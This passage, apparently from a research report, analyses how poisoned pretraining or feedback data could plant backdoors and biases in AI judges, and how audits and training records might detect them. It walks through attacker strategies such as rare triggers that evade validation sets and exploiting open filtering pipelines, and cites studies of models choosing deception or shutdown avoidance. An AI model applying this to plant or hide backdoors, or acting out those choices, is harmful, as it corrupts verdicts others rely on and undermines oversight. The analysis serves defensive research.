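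The trigger is a plausible explanation. Clean chat examples might change how a model compares brands in general, but would have less effect on its response to a string they never contain. If so, the merchant's teapot backdoor would be more likely to survive than a general preference for cinnamon. But a trigger isn't necessary for survival, since the beliefs that Zhang and colleagues planted survived without one.

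Another possible explanation is how varied the poisoned data was. Graf and colleagues used 40 short texts in each experiment. At roughly 60 tokens per text, their largest model must have trained on each one about 20,000 times. Zhang and colleagues used about 4,000 different exchanges on 100 comparisons, and Hu and colleagues' declarations covered 10,000 topics in up to 50 styles. A model trained on the same few texts thousands of times may have learned the wording more than the preference, and fine-tuning in a different format could then hide most of what it learned. Larger models memorise more easily, which might explain why they kept less of the preference. This is speculation, because none of the three studies varied the number of different texts while holding everything else fixed.

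Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Alignment Pretraining* that an untriggered tendency can survive later training in a larger model. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data that included about 1% invented documents about AI systems behaving well or badly. They then asked the models to choose between two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the people in charge or avoiding shutdown. Before post-training, a model without the extra documents chose the misaligned action 45% of the time on the main set of questions. The documents about good behaviour reduced this to 9%, and those about bad behaviour raised it to 51%.

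All the models then went through the same fine-tuning and preference training, which included about 2.15 million conversations. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about good behaviour still chose the misaligned action only 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. However, the model trained on documents about bad behaviour also ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct in post-training. They also report that other ways of adding documents about bad behaviour led to lasting increases in misalignment.

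These results count against a general rule that larger models lose untriggered tendencies, but they do not show that a small amount of poison would survive in the same way, because 1% is ten times the highest rate in the other experiments. Survival also seems to depend on whether post-training reinforces or opposes the tendency. Developers train models to behave well, which reinforces one of these tendencies and opposes the other. They have no particular reason to oppose a preference for cinnamon in ordinary post-training, so it is harder to predict whether such a preference would survive.

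The results therefore do not directly contradict one another, because the experiments differ in too many ways at once. But they do show that a developer cannot assume clean post-training will remove behaviour planted through web data in pretraining, nor can an attacker assume it will survive.

### An experiment that would decide

One experiment could separate the main explanations by planting the same brand preference in four versions of a pretraining corpus. Two versions would include a trigger and teach the model to favour the brand only when the trigger is present. The other two would not. Within each pair, one version would repeat 40 short texts and the other would spread the same number of tokens over thousands of different documents. Every pretrained model would then go through both Graf and colleagues' fine-tuning and Hu and colleagues' three stages, and the same tests would measure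 probabilities and written answers.

If triggers protect a planted behaviour, the triggered preference would survive where the untriggered one fades, regardless of which texts carried it. If variety protects it, a preference that came from thousands of documents would survive with or without a trigger. If survival depends on post-training, the same pretrained model would keep the preference after one programme and lose it after the other. More than one of these explanations could hold, so the experiment needs all eight finished versions.

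With three random seeds, this takes 12 pretraining runs for each model size. Graf and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter run took about nine hours on four server nodes, so 12 runs would take less than a week. Hu and colleagues needed 4.5 days per run at 4 billion parameters on 16 processors, so 12 runs would take about 54 days on the same hardware. Both sizes are necessary because the two experiments gave conflicting results on the effect of size.

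The experiment should also include a final stage that trains each model to be a judge, which none of the models described here went through. Training on labelled verdicts might correct a general bias towards a brand if the examples happen to include that brand, but would be less likely to correct a preference that depends on a trigger.

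## What planted behaviour would do in a judge

A planted behaviour that survives post-training can do different damage in a judge than in a chatbot, because of who writes the text a judge reads and how its verdicts are used.

### How a judge differs from a chatbot

An attacker can set off a backdoor much more easily in a judge than in somebody else's chatbot, because the contestants write the text the judge reads. With a chatbot, the attacker has to get the trigger into a conversation between the chatbot and its user. The spice merchant only has to enter a recipe that mentions the blue teapot method. If the merchant owns a recipe-writing model, they can train it to use the phrase every time.

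Few people look closely at a judge's output. A chatbot's user may notice a strange reply, but a score of 8 out of 10 looks the same whether the answer deserved it or not. Even researchers who check their judges review only a small share of the verdicts. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models go along with breaches of research integrity, two AI judges graded 21,600 answers and people labelled 1,000 of them. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), people reviewed 198 answers, a 5% sample.

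A judge's verdicts may also train another model, which keeps what it learned after the developer replaces the judge. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a student model wrote five continuations for each list of numbers. A judge instructed to love a certain animal determined which continuations counted as best and worst, and the student trained on those pairs. An auditor reading them would have found only numbers. After training, the student favoured the judge's animal more than a control model did, and reversing the labels had the opposite effect. The results were clearer for cats and lions than for pandas.

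The experimental conditions favoured the effect. Student and judge were copies of the same model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and the main experiment ranked the continuations by the judge's internal probabilities instead of its written verdicts. Magistrali and colleagues describe the labels as carrying one bit per pair, but the judge's ranking also determined which two of the five continuations formed each pair. There are 20 ways to pick a best and a worst from five, so each prompt could carry up to log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits.

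A backdoor can pass from one model to another in a similar way. *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026) studies a training method in which a student model writes answers and a teacher model's probabilities serve as the feedback. Teachers with a backdoor passed it to students that started out clean. The transfer was weaker when teacher and student differed in size, at both poison rates compared (3% and 5%).

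### Triggered errors and the validation set

Developers usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes correlation with human judgement as the field's primary test. This test is almost useless against a backdoor with a rare trigger. If the trigger occurs in 1 of 100,000 ordinary inputs, the chance that a validation set of 1,000 such inputs contains it at least once is

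1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%.

*Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 judges on 1,994 samples. With a set that size, the chance is about 2%. Raising it to 50% would take about 69,000 inputs.

Even when the trigger does turn up, one wrong verdict in 1,000 lowers the measured accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. For a judge with 90% accuracy, the ordinary sampling error on 1,000 items is about 0.9 points, so nobody would notice. More generally, if q is the share of inputs that contain the trigger, A₀ the judge's accuracy without it and A₁ its accuracy with it, then

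expected accuracy = (1 − q) · A₀ + q · A₁.

If q is 0.00001, a judge loses at most 0.001 points even if it gets every triggered input wrong. But q is only the share of ordinary inputs that contain the trigger, and every recipe the merchant enters can contain it.

Training can raise q without the merchant's help. Suppose a model in training writes a million recipes and ten of them happen to contain the phrase. The judge ranks those ten first, the training algorithm makes the phrase more likely, and the next million recipes contain more of it. This would spread the error but also expose it, since anyone who read the recipes would notice the unusual number of teapots. A trigger made of random characters would reduce this risk for the attacker, because a model would almost never write it by chance.

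### Poisoned human feedback

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) gives an early measurement of the gap between A₀ and A₁. The hypothetical attacker is a dishonest annotator, one of the people whose comparisons train a reward model, which is then used to train a chat model.

The researchers took a public dataset of about 42,500 comparisons in which people had picked the less harmful answer. In some comparisons, they added a trigger word to the prompt and swapped the labels, so that the more harmful answer counted as the better one. They then tested the resulting reward models on about 2,200 other comparisons, with and without the trigger. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

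| Share of comparisons poisoned | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

Poisoning did not lower the accuracy a developer would normally measure. With the trigger present, the reward model preferred the harmful answer more than half the time once 0.5% of the comparisons (212) were poisoned. Reversing every verdict of a model with 74.1% accuracy would give a score of 25.9%, so the 27.2% in the last row is close to a complete reversal. The 13-billion-parameter model behaved much the same.

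The chat model was harder to corrupt than the reward model. Its backdoor appeared when about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned, ten times the share needed to corrupt the reward model. It also appeared at 3% if training went through the prompts twice or the attacker stuck to one harmful topic. A badly compromised judge can therefore train a model that shows no sign of the backdoor, so a model that looks clean is poor evidence that its judge is clean.

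Rando and Tramèr conclude from the two-pass run that the poison rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model is trained on. This seems to conflict with the near-constant count that Souly and colleagues found, but the second pass only repeats the same prompts, so the run does not really separate rate from number. The experiment also assumed that nobody checks the labels and that both training stages use the same prompts, which guarantees that the chat model is trained on prompts containing the trigger. An annotator who sets the labels also has far more control than someone who posts text on the web.

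Later estimates of how much poisoned feedback an attacker needs vary widely. *SAFER* (2025) cites an experiment in which 0.5% was enough to plant a backdoor through direct preference optimisation, and *GREAT* (2025) puts the range in earlier work at 1–5%. But *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis finding that an attacker may have to add a large poisoned set. These results concern different behaviours and training methods, so there is little reason to expect a single threshold. In *BadJudge*, researchers planted backdoors in evaluator models through the models' training data.

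An experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) suggests why a judge may be easier to corrupt than a chatbot. The researchers poisoned 10% of the preference pairs so that the better-rated answer took a negative view of AI. After training, a Pythia model and a Qwen model both assigned a higher probability to the attacker's answer on nearly all the poisoned pairs. But when they wrote their own answers to new prompts, the attack succeeded only 30% of the time for the Pythia model and 7% for the Qwen model. A judge only has to prefer the planted content when a contestant supplies it, while a chatbot has to produce it. However, the researchers measured the preference on pairs from the training data, so some of it may be memorisation.

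### A constant bias

An untriggered bias affects many more verdicts than a backdoor, each by much less. Suppose the judge gives each recipe a score and turns the difference into a probability. If s is the cinnamon recipe's lead on merit and b is the planted bonus, then

P(cinnamon wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s + b)).

With b = 0.2, the cinnamon recipe wins about 55% of evenly matched comparisons instead of 50%. The bonus hardly matters when one recipe is clearly better. At s = 3, it raises the cinnamon recipe's probability of winning from 95.3% to 96.1%.

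A validation set of 1,000 items might include 20 evenly matched comparisons with cinnamon on one side. The biased judge would pick cinnamon in about 11 of them instead of 10, which nobody could tell from chance. Over a training run with 10,000 such comparisons, it would pick cinnamon about 5,500 times instead of 5,000. Random errors mostly cancel over a run that long, but the 500 extra picks all push the new model towards cinnamon.

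People also disagree most about close comparisons, so the judge's slanted verdicts would look like ordinary differences of opinion. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, the judge's ratings of helpfulness had a correlation of only 0.42 with the average human rating, and the human raters agreed with one another even less. The merchant has an advantage because nobody thinks to look at cinnamon. Someone who did could count how often cinnamon recipes win, or swap the spices in otherwise identical recipes and see whether the verdict changes.

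A bias in a pretrained model can carry over into a judge built on it. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each one score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is, in one word. Those built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about achievement and ability, and those built on Gemma to words about love and friendship. In one pair from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the Llama version's top answer was a form of "Freedom" and the Gemma version's was a form of "Love". The same difference appeared in the underlying pretrained models.

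The researchers then trained their own reward models on both bases with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training, then levelled off and was still there after about 77,000 comparisons. Around 100,000 comparisons were enough to close most of it, but at that point a gap remained between Qwen-based reward models and those built on either of the other bases. Another team's models still had a large gap after more than 630,000. That team had used a method designed to preserve the base model's abilities, which may have preserved its biases too.

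This is good evidence that training a judge does not erase what it learned earlier, but much weaker evidence about poisoning. Nobody planted these biases, and they reflect differences between entire models. A few hundred planted documents about cinnamon might not have a comparable effect.

### Panels of judges

Taking a majority vote among judges from different companies works best as a safeguard when their faults are independent, but their training data often comes from the same sources. Graf and colleagues report that Common Crawl supplies all of DCLM and FineWeb, two open training corpora, and about 97% of the available documents in Dolma 3. Judges from different developers may therefore have trained on the same poisoned page.

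Suppose each of three judges has a 2% chance of carrying the merchant's backdoor. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least two have it is

3 · 0.02² · 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12%.

If all three learned the behaviour from the same pages or none did, the probability is still 2%, and using a panel has not reduced it. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, because developers filter the crawl differently and, as Pallakonda and colleagues found, even models trained on identical data can differ widely.

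Judges' ordinary errors do overlap a good deal. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the average correlation ρ between the errors of ten judges, which were five open models with two prompt styles each. They converted it into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 · 0.206) ≈ 3.5.

For a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the correlation ρ was 0.56, so three judges from three companies provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In *SciIntBench*, the two judges agreed with each other on 96.3% of answers, but each agreed with the human majority on only about 91% of the audited answers.

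There is little evidence that judges make the same errors because they trained on the same web data. Hossain and colleagues did not identify the cause. They found a correlation of only 0.07 between frontier models and small open ones, although both kinds probably trained on much of the same web text. Mislabelled benchmark items could account for some of the overlap, since accurate judges would all appear wrong on them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models with the same developer or base architecture, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more alike as models become more capable. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) lists shared training among several possible causes that its data cannot separate.

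These correlations are also measured on ordinary inputs, which do not activate a backdoor. Two judges could have uncorrelated errors on those inputs and still share a trigger. Choosing a panel for low error correlation is sensible for other reasons, but it does not rule out a shared backdoor.

### The missing end-to-end demonstration

No published experiment appears to have traced poison from a web page through pretraining to the verdicts of a general-purpose judge, though one may exist. Different researchers have demonstrated the individual steps. Hu and colleagues observe that earlier work on pretraining poisoning tested what chatbots write, and their own experiment tested an agent.

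| Link | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Web page to training corpus | *Anti-AI in the Wild* found a page of tarpit output in FineWeb | The page was word salad, with no known effect on a model |
| Corpus to pretrained model | Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents | They put the documents straight into the training data |
| Pretrained model to finished model | Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived three stages of post-training | The strongest results took about 500,000 poisoned documents |
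| Pretrained model to judge | Christian and colleagues traced reward models' biases to their base models | Nobody had planted the biases |
| Judge to the model it trains | Rando and Tramèr's reward model passed on its backdoor | The attacker poisoned the human feedback, not web text |

Multiplying the success rates in these rows would not give the odds of the whole attack succeeding, because each experiment used a different behaviour and amount of poison. The largest gap is in the fourth row. Nobody seems to have planted a specific preference in pretraining and then checked whether a judge built on that model acts on it. A first test could take fairly little compute, since researchers could train existing poisoned models on labelled verdicts without repeating the pretraining. Hu and colleagues' agents with 4 billion parameters might be large enough, but their backdoor concerns a command,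 not a preference between two answers.

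## What training records can and cannot establish

People deciding whether to trust an AI judge often have little to go on except its developer's training records. These might be a short summary of sources, a full list of web addresses, a hashed copy of the corpus, or a log detailed enough for someone else to repeat the training run. More detailed records leave less room for error and dishonesty, but even the best do not show why a stranger wrote a particular comment in the training data.

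### Summaries of sources

Laws on training data have so far mostly required summaries. California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of the datasets they used, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*. Chambers' legal guide *Trade Secrets 2026* adds that the summary must address twelve topics and that the law applies to systems "publicly available to Californians for use". The law therefore seems to exempt an AI judge that a company uses only in-house to train its other models.

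The law is in force, but its future is uncertain. xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, sued to stop California from enforcing it, and in March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend it while the case continues. The judge found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and did not decide whether the law is constitutional (law firm Jones Walker, *When courts become the regulator*). According to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026), the appeal judges who heard the case on 18 November seemed sceptical of xAI's arguments. They had published no decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

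Popular AI also describes an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on one of their drawings. The illustrator might find a dataset's source and collection dates in such a summary, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. An auditor looking for the spice merchant's comment on a baking blog would have the same problem.

The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Developers using the European Commission's template for it, issued in July 2025, name large public datasets. For scraped pages, they list only the top 10% of domains by volume of content, so a small baking blog would probably not appear.

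AI companies voluntarily disclose little about their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness, and training data was one of the areas where they disclosed least. Scores averaged about 41 and ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. Alibaba, whose Qwen3 32B supplied some of Olmo 3's rewards, was one of three influential open-model developers whose scores averaged 30. Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher than the rest, but mostly on topics like usage policies.

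The average had been 58 a year earlier. Part of the fall comes from changes to the index, which added companies and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), "raise[d] the bar for several indicators". But some companies also withdrew information. AI21 Labs, for example, published in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training, but no longer did so in 2025.

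An auditor would learn little about poisoning from even a high score on this index. For several of the data indicators, developers need to list only the five largest sources of a given type. The most useful indicators cover whether a third party has direct access to the data and whether an outsider could recreate it from the description, because a summary alone is only the developer's claim.

### Lists of addresses

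A full list of addresses lets an auditor check for known propaganda sites and see how much text came from each domain. It does not preserve the text, so it does not protect against split-view poisoning. If the list also identifies the crawl that each page came from, an auditor can look up the stored copy in Common Crawl's public archive. The auditor cannot do this for pages that a company fetched with its own private crawler.

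An auditor can also use the addresses and the archive to decide which pages to examine more closely. Graf and colleagues suggest flagging pages where anyone can post without an account. They also suggest comparing copies of the same page from different crawls to find comments added in between. Most new comments are harmless, so this would only narrow the search.

An address may not identify who wrote a text, even if nobody left a comment. The web part of Olmo 3's corpus had 38.7 billion documents after basic filtering, and Ettinger and colleagues removed about two thirds of them as exact copies. They then grouped near-identical pages and kept only the most recently crawled page in each group. The remaining address may therefore belong to a site that copied the text. In principle, the merchant could exploit this by copying a popular cake recipe to a new site and adding a sentence about cinnamon.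 If the crawler visited the copy last, it might replace the original in the training data, though the list would then at least give the merchant's own address.

### Hashed copies of the corpus

Keeping a copy of the text establishes what the developer collected, and a hash shows whether anyone has changed the copy since. Text is fairly easy to store. After Ettinger and colleagues removed duplicates, Olmo 3's pool of web pages took up 36.5 terabytes uncompressed, which fits on a few large hard drives. Storage costs are a reason to publish only the addresses of billions of images, but they are a weak reason to do the same for a text corpus.

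A matching hash proves only that the data hasn't changed since someone computed the hash. If the merchant's comment was already on the blog when the crawler came, the hash covers the comment too. A developer who publishes the hash before training can't secretly remove an embarrassing document afterwards, but a hash computed a year later can't reveal changes made before then.

The hash also has to be computed from the data the model was trained on. Olmo 3 is about the best public case. Its developers released the training mixes and the larger pools they drew them from, but they describe the released mixes as "reconstructions of the data sampled during our actual training runs". They say the reconstructions contain every token used in training, and there is no particular reason to doubt this. But anyone who hashes a reconstruction still has to rely on the developers' word that it matches the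 original.

A developer who does not want to publish a corpus could publish a hash of it instead. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) mentions a *Merkle tree*, which combines the hashes of individual documents into one. The developer can later show an auditor a single document and prove that it belongs to the hashed corpus without revealing the rest. The auditor could then choose documents at random and be sure that the developer had not swapped them for cleaner ones. But the hash would not prove that the developer had trained on that corpus and nothing else.

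### Logs that let others repeat the training

Choi and colleagues propose a way to check that claim. The developer gives an auditor a *training transcript*, which consists of the data in the order of training, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints (saved copies of the model's parameters). The auditor then picks a segment between two checkpoints, repeats the training on the data listed for it, and compares the result with the developer's next checkpoint. Two runs never match exactly, because of small differences in how hardware does arithmetic, so the auditor needs a measure of how far apart they are:

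error = ‖Ŵ − W₁‖ / ( ½ · (‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖) )

Here W₀ and W₁ are the developer's checkpoints at the start and end of the segment, Ŵ is the end point the auditor got, and ‖ ‖ is the distance between two sets of parameters. The error is small if Ŵ is close to W₁ compared with how far the model moved from W₀ to W₁.

Repeating every segment would take as much computation as the original training, so Choi and colleagues also use a test that takes less. A language model predicts text especially well just after training on it, and this advantage fades over time. The auditor can therefore measure whether each checkpoint does unusually well on the data that supposedly came just before it. In experiments with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, 1% of the data was enough to expose fake checkpoints that the researchers had made by averaging real ones.

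A dishonest developer might instead look for a second, innocent-looking dataset that leads to the same final model. To prevent this, the protocol requires the developer to derive the random seed for training from the data itself:

s = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r )

H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the documents, r is a number the developer chooses, and ∘ joins values end to end. The seed s determines the model's starting parameters and the order of the data. Changing one character in one document would change the entire order, and the checkpoints would no longer fit it. The developer has to set the seed this way before training starts, so nobody can add this protection to a finished model.

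The new tests use about 1.3% as much computing power as the training run, not counting any segments the auditor repeats. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of training one of their 32-billion-parameter models at $2.75 million over about 56 days. If the same percentage applied, checking that run would cost about $36,000.

These methods are much better at detecting large lies than small ones. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues secretly added data to one training segment. Adding 5% from a different source visibly changed how far the parameters moved, and repeating the segment confirmed it. But each segment had 1,000 batches of 491,520 tokens, so 5% was about 25 million tokens. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiment contained about 420,000 tokens, fewer than one of these batches contains. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions and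 cannot detect backdoors inserted this way.

The method also does not work for reinforcement learning, because the model produces its own data during training and nobody can hash that data in advance. Developers often use reinforcement learning to turn a general model into a judge. An auditor could use the method to check such a judge's pretraining, but not the stage that taught it to give verdicts.

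All of this protects against a developer who lies about the training data. If the merchant has poisoned a web page, the developer can report the data truthfully and still train a judge with a backdoor. The transcript lists the merchant's comment along with everything else, the checkpoints match, and the auditor correctly concludes that the model was trained on the stated data. If another laboratory repeated the whole run, its judge would also favour the blue teapot method. A different random seed might make the backdoor weaker or stronger, but that would not reveal that it exists.

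Few outsiders could attempt such a repeat anyway. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), which summarises Stanford University's annual AI Index, reports that developers release most models without their training code.

### The arithmetic of inspection

Suppose an auditor has the entire corpus and starts reading. If k of its N documents contain poison, and the auditor reads m documents chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one poisoned document is

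P(find one) = 1 − (1 − k/N)^m.

If 250 of a billion documents were poisoned, a reviewer would have to read a random sample of about 12 million to have a 95% chance of finding one. At one minute per document, that is 200,000 hours of reading, or about 100 years of full-time work for one person. Olmo 3's training mix has 3.87 billion documents, which would raise the required sample to about 46 million.

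This assumes that the reader recognises every poisoned document they read. If they recognise only one in ten, m rises tenfold to 120 million. If no reader could recognise the poison, m rises without limit.

Sampling works much better against attacks that poison a larger share of the data. In Hu and colleagues' main experiments the share was 0.1%, and at that rate a random sample of about 3,000 documents has a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned document. An auditor with access to the corpus and a week or two to work could therefore get good evidence against an attack of that size, provided the poison was recognisable.

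An automatic filter can scan every document, but it makes mistakes. Suppose it flags all 250 poisoned documents and 0.1% of the clean ones. In a corpus of a billion documents, that means a million clean ones, so only about one flagged document in 4,000 is poisoned. Counting the flags would not reveal the poisoning either. Even if the filter's errors were completely random, the number of clean documents flagged would typically vary by about 1,000 from one corpus to another, which would hide the extra 250.

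A developer can get around this problem by deleting everything the filter flags, which would remove all of the poison and only 0.1% of the data. A filter that caught only 90% of the poison would leave 25 documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment. The attacker would then have to get 2,500 documents into the corpus to have 250 left. So a filter could still be worth running even if it is nearly useless for proving that a corpus is clean.

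Probably no one has a filter this good for text that reads normally. Language models did poorly at finding the errors in Poison Fountain's output, and finding 250 poisoned documents in a billion with so few false alarms is much harder.

### The case for keeping records

The strongest argument for records is that they can rule out particular attacks, even if they can't rule out poisoning in general. For example, Ettinger and colleagues took no Common Crawl pages from after 31 December 2024 for Olmo 3. The 14 Poison Fountain documents that researchers found in Common Crawl's archive date from 2026, so those copies cannot be in Olmo 3's web data. The same cutoff probably excludes most of the 40,000 Pravda network pages that DFRLab counted, since nearly all of them entered the archive after November 2024. An auditor can draw these conclusions without reading any documents, as long as the cutoff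 date is correct.

Records of where pages came from also reduce how much an auditor has to read. If 3.4% of the billion documents had comment sections, as in Graf and colleagues' scan, and the merchant had posted all 250 pieces of poison there, an auditor could search only those documents. The number to read for a 95% chance of finding at least one piece would fall from 12 million to about 410,000. A careful search that found nothing would be evidence against poisoned comments, but not against poison that arrived in other ways.

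Records are most valuable after something has gone wrong. Suppose someone notices that the judge keeps awarding first prize to recipes with the phrase "blue teapot method". With only a summary of sources, the developer can do little more than guess at the cause. If they kept the corpus, they can search it for the phrase and see which sites the matching pages came from and when the crawler visited. They can also warn other developers who used the same pages, and delete those pages before training a replacement.

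A training log can show when a model was trained on each document. *OLMo* (2024), which describes an earlier model in the same family as Olmo 3, lists tools for seeing which data the model was trained on at each step, along with more than 500 checkpoints saved 1,000 steps apart. An investigator can test these checkpoints to find when a behaviour appeared, then check which documents the model was trained on just before that. The log can also show how often the model was trained on each document, which is not obvious from a list of the documents. Olmo 3's pool had 137 billion tokens of code, but its training mix had 409 billion, so the model was trained on the average piece of code about three times.

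The clearest way to prove that certain pages caused a behaviour would be to repeat the training without them and see whether the behaviour disappeared. Starting from a checkpoint would save very little computation. If 250 documents are spread at random through a training run, the first will arrive on average about 0.4% of the way through, so the investigator would have to repeat almost the whole run. Briefly training an existing checkpoint on the suspect pages, much as Souly and colleagues did with Pythia, would take much less computation. That could show that the pages can cause the behaviour, but not that they did so in the original run.

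Records can also make poisoning less likely in a judge that has shown no signs of it. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability h that the judge is poisoned is 1% before a check of the records, that the check catches 30% of poisoned judges, and that it never raises a false alarm. In the earlier formula, a is then 70%, b is 100%, and the probability after a pass is

(0.01 · 0.7) / (0.01 · 0.7 + 0.99 · 1) ≈ 0.7%.

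The table gives the result for other checks, starting from the same 1%.

| Poisoned judges that the check catches | Probability of poison after a pass |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 0.1% |
| 100% | 0% |

The 30% refers to judges, not documents. If a check had an independent 30% chance of catching each of 250 poisoned documents, it would almost certainly catch at least one and expose the attack. But documents written by the same attacker to the same recipe tend to pass or fail a check together, so many of them may be no easier to catch than one.

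For the same reason, repeated checks may help less than one would hope. Three independent checks that each caught 30% of poisoned judges would lower the probability from 1% to about 0.35%. But if all three look for the same signs, an attacker who gets past one will probably get past the others, and the probability stays close to 0.7%.

### What openness gives to attackers

Publishing detailed records can also help attackers, as Graf and colleagues point out. Projects such as Olmo publish their exact sources and filtering tools, so an attacker can run the tools on a draft before posting it. Graf and colleagues do not measure how much this helps, but their figures allow a rough estimate. An attacker who could tell in advance which pages would pass might need only about 350 comments to get 250 into the corpus, instead of about 6,300. This is an upper bound on the benefit, because pages change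 between crawls and the next corpus may use different filters.

Openness could also make checks less effective. If attackers used the published details to reduce the share of poisoned judges caught from 30% to 10%, a judge that passed would have a 0.9% chance of being poisoned instead of 0.7%. But many more people can search an open corpus for poison, and it is unclear which effect is larger. Secrecy also protects less than it appears to, because an attacker can practise on the open pipelines and hope that private ones work similarly.

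A developer could keep some of the benefits of both by publishing a hash of the corpus before training, giving auditors the full text, and keeping the details of the final filters private. In their protocol, Choi and colleagues already assume that the auditor can be trusted with secrets, and they suggest running the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. But outsiders would have to rely on the auditor's skill and honesty as well as the developer's.

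## Poisoned data that looks harmless to a reader

The inspection arithmetic depended on a reader recognising at least some poison on sight. Even if a developer has kept every document in a judge's training data and an auditor reads them all, the auditor may still miss the poison, because no single document has to state the planted behaviour or even mention its subject.

Each training text changes a model's parameters slightly, and changes in the same direction add up. Suppose a clean model uses a certain word in 10% of its answers, and a model that the spice merchant has biased uses it in 11%. The auditor can learn almost nothing from one answer containing the word. But the biased model uses it in about 1,100 of 10,000 answers instead of 1,000, and chance alone would typically shift the count by only about 30. A model trained on all 10,000 answers can learn a pattern that no reader would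 see in any one of them.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In *subliminal learning*, one model acquires another's trait from text that seems unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered the effect, and *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers instruct a *teacher* model to love owls, then have it continue short lists of numbers. They discard any continuation that contains something other than numbers and use the rest to fine-tune a *student*, which starts from the same base model as the teacher. The student never receives the instruction, yet afterwards it often names the owl as its favourite animal.

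How strongly the preference transfers depends on the training method. Feng and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both teacher and student, with cats instead of owls. After training on 25,800 lists with full fine-tuning, which can change every parameter, the student named the cat 3% of the time. It did so 87% of the time with the most restricted version of *low-rank adaptation*, which saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. These results are best cases for an attacker, because the researchers reported the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer each time. Even so, the same lists had almost no effect in one training run and a strong effect in another, so an auditor would need the training settings as well as the data.

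The main restriction is that the teacher and student mostly need to share a base model. Draganov, Dur and colleagues note in *Phantom Transfer* (2026) that the effect nearly vanished when a Qwen model learned from text written by GPT-4o. Cloud and colleagues suggest that two models with the same starting parameters respond to training in related ways, so a training step that brings the student's numbers closer to the teacher's also brings its other behaviour closer. Other researchers have proposed different mechanisms, and Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models, so the question remains open.

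This restriction makes subliminal learning a poor way to poison a web crawl. A model begins pretraining with random parameters, and an outsider would not have a teacher model that shares them. The risk is greater when a developer builds a judge by fine-tuning an open model on text that another version of the same model wrote. Training records help in that case because they can show which model wrote the text and whether it shares a base with the judge.

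Careful reading would not remove the risk in such a case. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) cites an experiment in which a preference survived faithful paraphrasing and even passed through text that explicitly contradicted it. The trait can also be more serious than a favourite animal: *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) cites two studies in which some misalignment passed from teacher to student.

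Preference data can give a model a trait even if the attacker writes none of it. Feng and colleagues tested a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026) that takes an existing dataset of preferred and rejected answers and keeps only the pairs in which an instruction to love owls would make a model favour the preferred answer more strongly. Training on those pairs can produce a preference for owls, though the effect varied with the dataset and settings. If someone chose a judge's training data this way, every comparison could be a real person's honest choice, accurately recorded, because the attacker would only have removed comparisons. An auditor would need the original dataset as well as the selected part to see that anything was wrong.

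### A secret absent from the corpus

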